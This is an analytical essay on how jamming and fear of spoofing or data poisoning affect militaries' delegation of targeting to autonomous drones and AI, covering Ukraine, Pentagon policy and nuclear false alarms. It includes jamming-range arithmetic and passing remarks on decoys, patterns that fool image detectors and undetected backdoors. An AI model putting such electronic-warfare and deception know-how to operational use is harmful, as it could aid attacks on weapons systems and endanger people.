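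Jamming is not new. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a field manual on jamming, explains how to calculate how much power a jammer needs and how far from the receiver it can be. JED, an electronic warfare trade journal, lists as a basic rule that jamming works better against longer links.

J/S rises during an attack because the drone flies away from its operator and towards whatever jammer protects the target. The link is therefore weakest near the target, where the operator most needs it. If the jammer stands beside a target 10 km from the operator, J/S is 10 at the halfway point, 810 when the drone is 1 km from the target, and about 15,000 at 250 metres.

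The drone sends its pictures back to the ground station, so their reception depends on the jammer's distance from the station. When J/S is 810 at the drone, it is about 8 at the ground station if the drone also transmits at 1 watt. An operator may still receive pictures for a while after losing control of the drone.

The formula exaggerates what a small jammer does in practice. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres. Low antennas, trees and buildings weaken the noise, and a jammer that has to cover many frequencies can put little power into each. Russia also runs large jammers that disrupt much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, has acknowledged that Ukrainian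 operators also have to cope with their own side's jamming.

These two kinds of Russian jamming have different implications for autonomy. A small jammer beside the target cuts the link in the last seconds, usually after the operator has had a chance to pick the target. A large one may cut it before the operator has seen a target. No public figures seem to exist on how often each happens.

### Changing frequencies

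The simplest response is to keep the link and make it harder to jam. In frequency hopping, the controller and the drone switch channels together many times a second, in a sequence the enemy doesn't know. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) explains that noise on one frequency misses most of the hops, while noise across the whole band needs immense power. Sweeping quickly through the band takes less power but lets some data through.

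In an example from CounterUAVHub's *Jammer Effectiveness Calculator*, a jammer that sweeps a band 83 megahertz wide gets only 2.4 percent of its power into the 2-megahertz channel a radio is using. This reduces the 1,000-fold advantage in the earlier example to 24-fold. If the link fails once the noise is as strong as the signal, frequency hopping cuts the distance at which the jammer can break the link from 32 km to about 5 km.

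Even then, the jammer's signal is stronger than the operator's near the target. A relay drone can help by repeating the operator's signal from closer to the attack drone. If the relay is 2 km from the attack drone and transmits at 1 watt, frequency hopping lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) to about 1, roughly the point where the link might hold.

The enemy can respond by building a jammer for a particular radio. *UAV Traffic Management* describes a test of one such jammer, built from a simple software-defined radio, against two common remote-control systems. It worked at 2.4 and 5.7 times the distance of a sweeping jammer with the same power. Ukrainian makers now offer small drones with variable frequencies and swappable parts so that units can adapt them at the front, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

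### Locking the target before the link drops

The next response is to have a human choose the target before the link fails. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed. Once the pilot has locked the software on to a target, terminal guidance takes over.

The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, shows how this works. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use the targeting function. During the flight, the screen shows how strong the interference is. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through. Near the target, the pilot picks a point on the screen and the drone dives at it, even if the target is moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link survives, the pilot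 can still adjust the aim. The drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily its weakest part.

With the cruise mode, a pilot who loses the link in a jammed zone can still recover the picture beyond it and choose the target then.

Terminal guidance works against a local jammer only if the drone locks on to its target before it enters the jammed area. A drone that locks on at 500 metres is still outside a 300-metre jamming radius. At 100 km/h it takes 18 seconds to cover those 500 metres, and in that time the pilot may be unable to call it off if a civilian car pulls up. From 2 km, the longest lock range CSIS reports, the flight takes 72 seconds at the same speed. A longer lock range therefore makes the drone harder to jam, but it also increases the time between the pilot's decision and the strike.

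Russia has put a cruder version into mass production on the Molniya, a foam and plywood strike drone that volunteers first built in garages. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has a basic homing system. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without identifying it as a tank or a bus. A pattern designed to make a detector mislabel a tank therefore has no label to change, although smoke or a second vehicle crossing in front might still disrupt the tracking.

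Claims about more advanced weapons call for caution. ZALA, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, has credited it with hitting fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian sea drone. Ukrainian specialists who analysed footage of such a strike told Bondar that the flight path looked as if a person was steering. But a Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid he called "Ira" for the final approach. Both accounts could be true, since an operator doesn't have to use terminal guidance on every strike.

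In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering weekly, Valle (2026) describes drones that pilots fly by hand until the last stretch. Valle considers full autonomy technically possible but hardly desirable for militaries.

But the pilot's choice can amount to approving a target that the software has identified. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Мартищенко quotes a soldier who praised software that draws a box around a target a kilometre away, which the pilot may not see. If the box marks a decoy, the pilot cannot tell until the drone gets closer, and by then the link may be lost.

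### Finding the way by camera

A drone has to reach the target area before terminal guidance is much use. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare systems about 60 km wide along the border, where they can lose both satellite navigation and the link to their operators. They navigate instead by matching the ground to stored data, and follow a planned route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid air defences.

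This is a great deal of autonomy in navigation but almost none in targeting. Analysts and intelligence officers prepare a 15-to-20-page plan for each attack by the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. CSIS found that operators still flew the final approach mainly by hand, even against targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how they maintained the link to the drone.

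Navigation by camera also has limits. Skydio, a US company that has sent about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, could at first use cameras to track the drones' motion only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked up too few distinct features from higher up. It has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

### Drones said to choose their own targets

The Russian V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km, goes furthest. Ukrainian technicians found modems for the mobile phone network in V2Us captured in June and July 2025, but those captured in October and November had no modem or other outside link. They navigate with onboard sensors, including a laser altimeter, and reportedly search for targets with YOLOv5, a public image detector.

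Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon. The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody can steer or recall the later drones, but it doesn't prove that they choose targets, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates and explode there. The evidence that they choose targets comes from the onboard computer, the software and reports of how the drones behave. In the most striking report, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us captured one and two months later still had modems, so an operator could have directed that attack.

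CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's drones are. *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote two months later, states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is that Russia has sent drones into combat that nobody can control after launch and that probably pick some of their own targets.

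If so, the V2U has no link to jam, but it also gives up most of the protection a person provides, because nobody can refuse a strike. It also can't report what it hit, so its owner may not learn that a decoy or a painted pattern fooled it. Ukraine has captured copies of the drone to study, and attackers can practise on the public version of YOLOv5.

UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) calls electronic warfare one of the main drivers of autonomy, but a Ukrainian expert interviewed for it expects drones to keep a human operator in the short and medium term. One reason he gives is that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He does accept a drone that an operator guides to the target area and that searches by itself once the link fails. The 2012 version of the US directive told designers of semi-autonomous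 weapons to prevent this kind of independent search.

Once a drone carries a camera and a small computer to survive jamming, much of the remaining work of making it more autonomous is software, which makes this step tempting. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a terminal guidance module with both parts for about $50 to $100. According to CSIS, the module is the first stage of a five-stage plan, followed by automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing.

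### The results, and who counted them

In 2026, Ukraine ran its first large trial of terminal guidance in which every maker faced the same scenario. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, the ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, invited seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass.

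| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike success without onboard guidance | About 10–20% | CSIS, from interviews, 2025 |
| Strike success with onboard guidance | About 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews, 2025 |
| AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000, out of nearly 2 million drones | CSIS |
| Launches in September 2025 | About 2,200 Molniya-2, about 400 Lancet | Bondar, citing a Russian news site |
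| Makers that passed Ukraine's trial | 6 of 7 | Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, September 2026 |
| Hits with AI guidance, change during 2026 | Up tenfold | Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, September 2026 |

The most important figures here, the hit rates, come from people who build or use the drones. They also reflect more than jamming. CSIS lists pilot error, video delays of two to three seconds, hills that block the signal and fast-moving targets as other causes of failure, and onboard guidance helps with all of them. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without it. For them, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be at most about 2.7 times as high, compared with at least 3.5 times as high for the average crew. It is unknown how much of either gain comes from overcoming jamming.

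The trial is better evidence because every maker faced the same task, but the pass mark of at least two hits in three attempts was low. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one that hits 60 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance. The ministry also didn't mention jammers or decoys in its announcement. Having the pilot let go of the controls simulates a lost link, but it doesn't test whether an enemy could fool the camera.

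Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* also reported the tenfold rise, but there is no published starting number. If onboard guidance produced 1 percent of Ukraine's hits in January and the total stayed level, it would now produce 10 percent. In the same announcement, the ministry insists that a human makes the decision to use AI. The figure is therefore evidence that delegation of the final approach is growing rapidly, but it gives little information about delegation of the choice of target.

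Price explains some of the spread. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. CSIS reports that onboard guidance lets one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. An army short of pilots and drones would want onboard guidance even if it had no effect on jamming. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz names greater autonomy to avoid jamming as one of several innovations behind Ukraine's recent gains, alongside longer range and success in the Black Sea.

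### A glass thread instead of a radio link

Fibre-optic drones are the main counterexample to the claim that jamming forces militaries to remove the human operator. Each drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre behind it, which connects it to the operator's station. Commands and pictures travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. An intruder would have to reach the fibre itself to send false commands. The operator can watch a clear picture until impact and turn the drone away in the last second.

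The main drawback of the fibre is its weight. Standard coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km weighs 0.7 kg and 20 km weighs 1.4 kg, without the spool and its casing. A drone that can lift 2 kg, the minimum payload in the Ukrainian trial, would have less than 1.3 kg left for explosives with 10 km of fibre and less than 0.6 kg with 20 km. The extra weight also drains the battery faster.

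A drone guided by fibre can fly only as far as its spool reaches, so fibre cannot be used for strikes on refineries hundreds of kilometres away. The thread can also snag on trees, power lines or ruined buildings and snap, and a sharp turn can drag it into the propellers. Pilots have to plan routes around these risks, and several drones flying from the same place can cut each other's threads.

Bondar argues that the Molniya's homing system resists jamming about as well as a fibre-optic cable, without the cable's reductions in range, payload and battery life. This is true only after the operator has locked on to a target. Until then, a radio-controlled Molniya can still lose its link, while a fibre-optic drone stays connected during the search. Fibre is therefore better where jamming covers the whole approach and the target is within the cable's reach.

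### Weighing a lost link against a wrongful strike

The choice between a remotely controlled drone and one that finds its own target can be written as an inequality. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Chance that the link survives until the strike | 0.2 or 0.9 |
| h | Hit rate when the link works | 0.8 |
| a | Hit rate with onboard targeting, if the enemy doesn't deceive it | 0.6 |
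| d | Chance that the enemy deceives the drone | 0.2 |
| m | Chance that a deception leads to a wrongful strike | 0.1 |
| V | Value of hitting the target | – |
| C | Cost of a wrongful strike | – |

The remotely controlled drone is worth LhV on average. The autonomous one is worth (1 − d)aV from hits, minus dmC for wrongful strikes. Autonomy wins when

(1 − d)aV − dmC > LhV

With heavy jamming, L = 0.2, this becomes 0.48V − 0.02C > 0.16V. Autonomy is better only if the harm from a wrongful strike, C, is less than 16 times the value of a successful one, V. When the link usually works, L = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.72V, and autonomy is never better, even if C is zero.

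| Chance that the link survives | Autonomy wins if C is below |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16V |
| 0.4 | 8V |
| 0.5 | 4V |
| 0.6 or more | Never |

C could easily exceed the limit of 16V if the target is a supply truck and the wrongful strike kills ten friendly soldiers, but it could well be lower if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city. The same army might reasonably reach different answers for different targets.

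The inequality leaves out the chance that the enemy deceives the operator, which biases it against autonomy. If the enemy deceived operators as often as machines, with the same results, the limit on C at L = 0.2 would rise from 16V to 22V. At L = 0.9, autonomy would still never be the better choice, because the onboard system hits less often.

The original inequality overstates the case for full autonomy because it leaves out terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself to the target after the pilot locks on. Suppose jamming lets only 20 percent of links survive until impact, but 70 percent last until the pilot has locked on. If the drone then hits 60 percent of the time and, as in the original inequality, nobody fools the pilot, terminal guidance is worth 0.42V, compared with 0.16V for plain remote control. A drone that finds its own target is worth more than 0.42V only if C is below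 3V. Terminal guidance therefore provides most of the benefit that full autonomy seemed to offer under jamming, unless the link usually fails before the pilot can see a target.

Fibre raises L. If four in five fibres survive and the pilot still hits 80 percent of the time, the drone is worth 0.64V, and autonomy is never the better choice. If the heavy spool and smaller warhead reduce the pilot's success rate to 50 percent, the value falls to 0.40V, and autonomy is better when C is below 4V. L is zero beyond the end of the spool.

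The calculation's biggest weakness is that the enemy can influence both L and d. An army that switches to autonomous drones gives its enemy a reason to spend less on jammers and more on decoys and painted patterns. If that doubles d to 0.4, the limit on C at L = 0.2 falls from 16V to 5V. A single trick that works on every copy could raise d further. At d = 0.9, an autonomous drone does worse than a remotely controlled one whose link survives only one time in five, however little harm a wrongful strike does.

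## Whether fear of interference has slowed delegation in practice

Evidence that fear of spoofing, hacking or data poisoning has slowed delegation would be a programme that a military delayed, a function it left out or a system it withdrew for this reason. A handful of public decisions look like examples, but most did not transfer any decision from a machine to a person.

### Five candidates

Ukraine stopped using the Excalibur shell mainly because of Russian jamming, but people chose the targets both before and after the jamming.

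In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones made by DJI, a Chinese company, because of cyber vulnerabilities. Rivalry with China probably added to the Army's concern. Soldiers flew these drones by remote control, so the order didn't change how much the Army delegated to machines.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is harder to classify. The department feared that Anthropic might alter the model, which would be interference by a supplier rather than an enemy. But Anthropic wanted to withhold a function because it worried about ordinary errors, and the Pentagon objected to that limit.

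The closest example of a military withholding a function because of interference is a 2012 US rule against selecting new targets after losing a communications link, which the Pentagon dropped in 2023. The rule applied whether the link was lost to jamming or to a fault such as a broken radio.

In June 2026 a House committee proposed cutting nearly $137 million in research money from the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone "wingman". MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports the cut but gives no reason for it. The cut may not reflect caution about autonomy, because committees also trim programmes that are late or have money left over.

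| Decision | Part played by interference | Other causes | Did it keep or return a decision to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine stops firing Excalibur, 2023 | Main cause | More shells needed per hit, itself a result of jamming | No |
| US Army stops using DJI drones, 2017 | Main stated cause | Rivalry with China | No |
| Pentagon removes Claude, 2026 | Fear that the supplier would alter the model | Quarrel over the supplier's limits | No |
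| US rule on lost links, 2012–2023 | One of several ways to lose a link | Faults and accidents | Yes, the choice of new targets |
| House committee cuts drone wingman research, 2026 | None stated | Unknown | No |

The most informative cases may be secret, because a military that learned how to fool its own drones would have strong reason not to disclose it. Suppose militaries had halted 20 programmes over such findings, and each halt had a 10 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If each halt had only a 2 percent chance of becoming public, it would be about 67 percent. A lack of public cases is therefore good evidence against a large slowdown in delegation only if such halts tend to become public.

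### What officers say they trust

Surveys could show whether fear of enemy interference makes officers delegate less to AI, but the main ones didn't include that question. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are senior enough to influence policy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the results for AI that advises on strategic decisions.

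He used a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher varies several features of an imaginary system at random and participants judge the result. The effect of one feature is

effect = average trust in systems with the feature − average trust in systems without it

Because the other features vary at random, their influence tends to cancel out. This lets the researcher separate the effect of human control, for example, from that of civilian casualties. An ordinary question about "trust in AI" would mix the two.

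Officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, when it was more precise and when a person kept some control. International oversight also raised trust, as did a good balance between mission success and harm to civilians and soldiers. Rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko thinks the results probably apply to tactical decisions too, though an officer judging strategic advice is in a different position from one watching a drone's video.

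In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko says he varied nine attributes covering how militaries use the technology, with what outcomes and under what oversight. He doesn't list enemy interference among the factors that shaped trust. It could have affected trust indirectly, since he defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected, and an officer may doubt that a weapon open to spoofing will do so. But the finding that officers like human control doesn't show whether they want protection from hackers, from the machine's own errors or from blame.

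A future experiment could settle this by varying interference and human control together. Suppose officers rate their trust from 1 to 5, with these invented averages:

| What the officer reads about the enemy | Trust with human approval | Trust without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 3.8 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Spoofs the weapon's sensors | 3.4 | 2.4 | +1.0 |
| Jams the operator's link | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |

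In this example, spoofing adds 0.4 to officers' preference for human approval, while jamming makes them prefer autonomy. A survey question about "interference" in general could average the two and show almost no overall effect.

Low trust might not delay a weapon. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons they don't trust. If that is common, even a survey that found a strong fear of spoofing would be a poor guide to what militaries build.

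The West Point experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* has a clearer sample, but it also provides little evidence about enemy interference. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries. The experiment varied who gave the advice but did not vary whether an enemy had corrupted it.

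The sample is also too small to reliably detect small differences. If about half of each group gave a certain answer, and each person counted once, a gap of less than roughly 7 percentage points could easily be chance. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director emailed 529 of them, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 percent finished the survey. They are future officers who have not yet approved a weapon or commanded a unit that depends on one.

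### The targeting doctrine and the British comparison

The US joint targeting doctrine guides how the armed forces decide what to attack, so it is better evidence than a survey. The April 2026 revision foresees a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, with AI starting actions while a person monitors them. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revision gives two reasons for possibly going further, to complete autonomy: the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI.

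The doctrine's cautions have little to do with hackers. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible whatever tool they use. The revision added material on civilian harm, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation of a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The warning against over-reliance does help whether the model is simply mistaken or an enemy has deceived it. The Pentagon hasn't released the document, though, and it may discuss spoofing in passages Bloomberg didn't quote.

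According to one passage Bloomberg quoted, AI software may counter false information by quickly comparing data from several platforms. This extends the defence of checking one sensor against another, but it would help less if the same poisoned model interpreted all the data.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, but AI does much of the work before a person gives approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that, before 2026, a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and combines intelligence data, to match the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information within minutes that once took hours or days. GPS interference was widespread in that war, but it evidently didn't deter them from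 using Maven. This is limited evidence, since GPS spoofing affects a program that analyses images less than a drone that needs to know its location.

British policy uses different wording but could allow similar weapons. A 2024 defence ministry document, which Lushenko quotes, says that those responsible must always consider meaningful human control across a system's full life, which need not mean approving each strike. The ministry bases its case on responsibility, so British policy offers little support for the idea that fear of interference limits autonomy. Senior British officers seem to think about AI much as American ones do. Lushenko cites a 2025 survey by Miron and colleagues at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, which found largely similar factors behind their attitudes.

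### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon's largest decision on autonomy in 2026 was to speed it up. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The Army issued its own orders the next day. According to National Law Review, the systems the Army wants to field faster by fiscal 2028 include autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery), combat vehicles and machines that breach obstacles.

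In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide what they buy, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". MeriTalk adds that the letter doesn't say when operational testing will begin. Judging drones by results would expose one that can't cope with the jamming used against it, but could easily miss a dormant backdoor.

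West and Strasiser's latest memorandum, of 30 November, is a one-page list of deadlines. The project was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month, and have a nominee for commander ready by 7 January 2027. According to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law. Vincent mentions no deadline for tests against jamming or spoofing, though such a short plan for setting up a headquarters might omit them anyway.

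Money is the most visible obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. The administration wants $350 billion for defence from that bill, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The House's budget resolution allows at most $60 billion in all, according to Greenberg Traurig. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators have offered the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group an extra $3 billion through the ordinary budget, about 6 percent of the amount requested for drones.

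The stopgap funding law adds a further delay, because the department can't start new programmes or raise production rates until full-year funding arrives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the extra money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. If the money doesn't arrive, he might put cheap autonomous weapons ahead of more elaborate ones, which could raise autonomy's share of what the department buys.

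Other critics object to the command's structure. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, told Defense One that combatant commands normally operate forces, and that one built around buying equipment would need many new legal powers. He would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, which repeats his remarks, mentions no objection based on hacking or spoofing. The experts were discussing how to organise a headquarters, so the omission doesn't show they think the drones are secure.

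### Faster approvals with more checks

Some of the year's rules make it harder to delay a weapon, whatever the reason. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued a November memorandum on counter-drone systems in corrected form. Under the memorandum, officials are to treat delay as an operational risk, and an official who refuses a request must write down why. If no answer comes within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.

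The memorandum also aims to cut the time needed to approve systems for use on military networks from months to days or weeks, provided they have already passed tests. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, says that services must not repeat a weapons safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. A new enemy spoofing method may not count as a change to the system. Many counter-drone weapons aren't autonomous, so the memorandum is only indirect evidence about delegation, but it shows how the Pentagon weighs delay against the risks that reviews are meant to find.

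The September 2026 instruction on software requires people to review AI-written changes to critical functions and teams to assess outside components for foreign influence. It also calls for oversight to keep pace with delivery, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

Both versions of Congress's fiscal 2027 defence bill combine faster adoption of AI with checks on it. The House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities, bring at least three more weapons into a trial of near-real-time cyber monitoring, and create a framework to put AI models into use faster. The Senate committee's version would require records of how a weapon chose its targets and a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control. The fail-safe wouldn't help an operator whose link the enemy has jammed, so it deals better with malfunctions than with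 interference. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate version also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes further proposals to ban certain suppliers and assess supply-chain risk.

None of this was law by the end of November. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July, and the House passed its own on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Huber (2026) reports in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that negotiators were still working on a final text on 28 November. If the bills expire in January, the new Democratic committee leaders might want more checks. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly.

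### A brake, a detour or more tests

In Ukraine, both sides have given drones more autonomy under intense jamming. If fear of interference slowed delegation, the armies under the heaviest electronic attack should instead delegate least. Militaries should also remove autonomous functions after tests expose a weakness. The old lost-link rule partly fits that prediction, but the Pentagon dropped the rule. Militaries might still have delegated even faster without the fear. American officers still approve strikes, for example, but the law, unreliable models and habit could explain that just as well.

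Fear of interference may change which tasks militaries delegate rather than slow delegation. If so, machines would take over first where an enemy can jam or spoof a signal, and people would stay in control where they have a link the enemy can't jam. Ukraine fits both predictions. Drones took over navigation and the final approach, while pilots using fibre-optic cables kept steering all the way to the target. But onboard guidance has other benefits and would have spread to some extent without jamming. Comparing units on heavily and lightly jammed parts of the front would help separate these causes. The explanation is less convincing in Washington, where officials mostly cite speed, numbers and cost as their reasons for delegating.

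The third possibility is that fear of interference adds tests and paperwork without changing the timetable. Much of the American record looks like this, as policies meant to speed things up also include vulnerability reports, supplier checks and human review of code. But the counter-drone memorandum shortens reviews, and the proposed cut to the independent test office could leave some of the added tests undone.

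Public evidence suggests that fear of interference has mainly led forces at the front in Ukraine to find ways around it, and has mainly led Washington to add tests. There is much less evidence in either case that it has slowed delegation. Project Agincourt could change that for the United States. If one of its competitions produces a drone that hits its targets but fails against spoofing, West and Strasiser will have to decide whether to hold it back or field it on schedule.

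## Nuclear command and control

Fear of enemy interference seems to have done little to slow delegation to AI in conventional war. Nuclear weapons look different, because the United States and China have both said publicly that people must control the decision to use them. But those people rely on computers to detect an attack, and an enemy could try to corrupt the computers' output.

### From sensor to launch order

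Two US senators described the American warning system in 1980, after a series of false alarms. The equipment has changed since Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, but the stages are still a useful guide:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then track the missiles themselves.
2. Computers analyse the readings and send the results to command posts.
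3. Duty officers at four command posts compare what they see in a "missile display conference". If the threat looks possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people.
4. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who decides whether to launch.
5. The order goes out as a coded message, and crews check the codes before they act.

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched one would have taken less. Detecting and assessing the attack would have taken up most of that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

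An enemy could feed false information into a missile warning system by imitating a missile's heat or radar echo, altering the software that interprets the readings, or changing the data on their way to a command post. Forging a launch order would be harder, because the intruder would need valid codes, but blocking a genuine one might only require jamming or damaging communications.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

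On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning system. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, forwarded with the White House note *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Some of their data went directly to other command posts, where officers noticed the mismatch within a minute. The conference assessing the warning judged it false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, had taken off.

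The 1980 alarms came from a communications device. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. On 3 June a faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, began replacing some zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Later the command's display showed 2,020 missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 200 and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

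Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, adds that the false data never appeared on NORAD's screen, because it received its information by another route.

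The two senators concluded that the system had worked, since people caught the machine's error. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, gives a more critical account. The officers could see sensor data showing no attack, yet they still gave weight to a display of random numbers. Ten minutes after convening their first conference, they called the more serious one, although they already thought the data was false. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the incident lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and Strategic Air Command sent the crews to their aircraft again.

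Both readings fit the evidence. People kept the false alarms from escalating anywhere near a launch, but they took military precautions based on information they had good reason to doubt.

Sources disagree about which false alarm came closest to reaching President Carter. Brzezinski received a call in the middle of the night reporting 2,200 missiles, and learned it was a false alarm a minute before he meant to wake Carter. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits a call in the middle of the night, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

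On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked such warnings, didn't believe the report because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two more reasons: he didn't trust the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

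Petrov probably didn't prevent a war single-handedly. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision, and Soviet forces were probably prepared to wait for nuclear explosions on their own soil before launching. But he correctly judged that the computer's warning was false.

### What accidents can and can't prove

None of these alarms came from an enemy, so they support the case for human control as a defense against hackers only by analogy. The officers in 1980 noticed the fault partly because the chip inserted 2s at random, which made different screens show different attacks. A skilled intruder would try to make the screens agree, show hundreds of missiles instead of five, and wait for a political crisis in which an attack seemed plausible.

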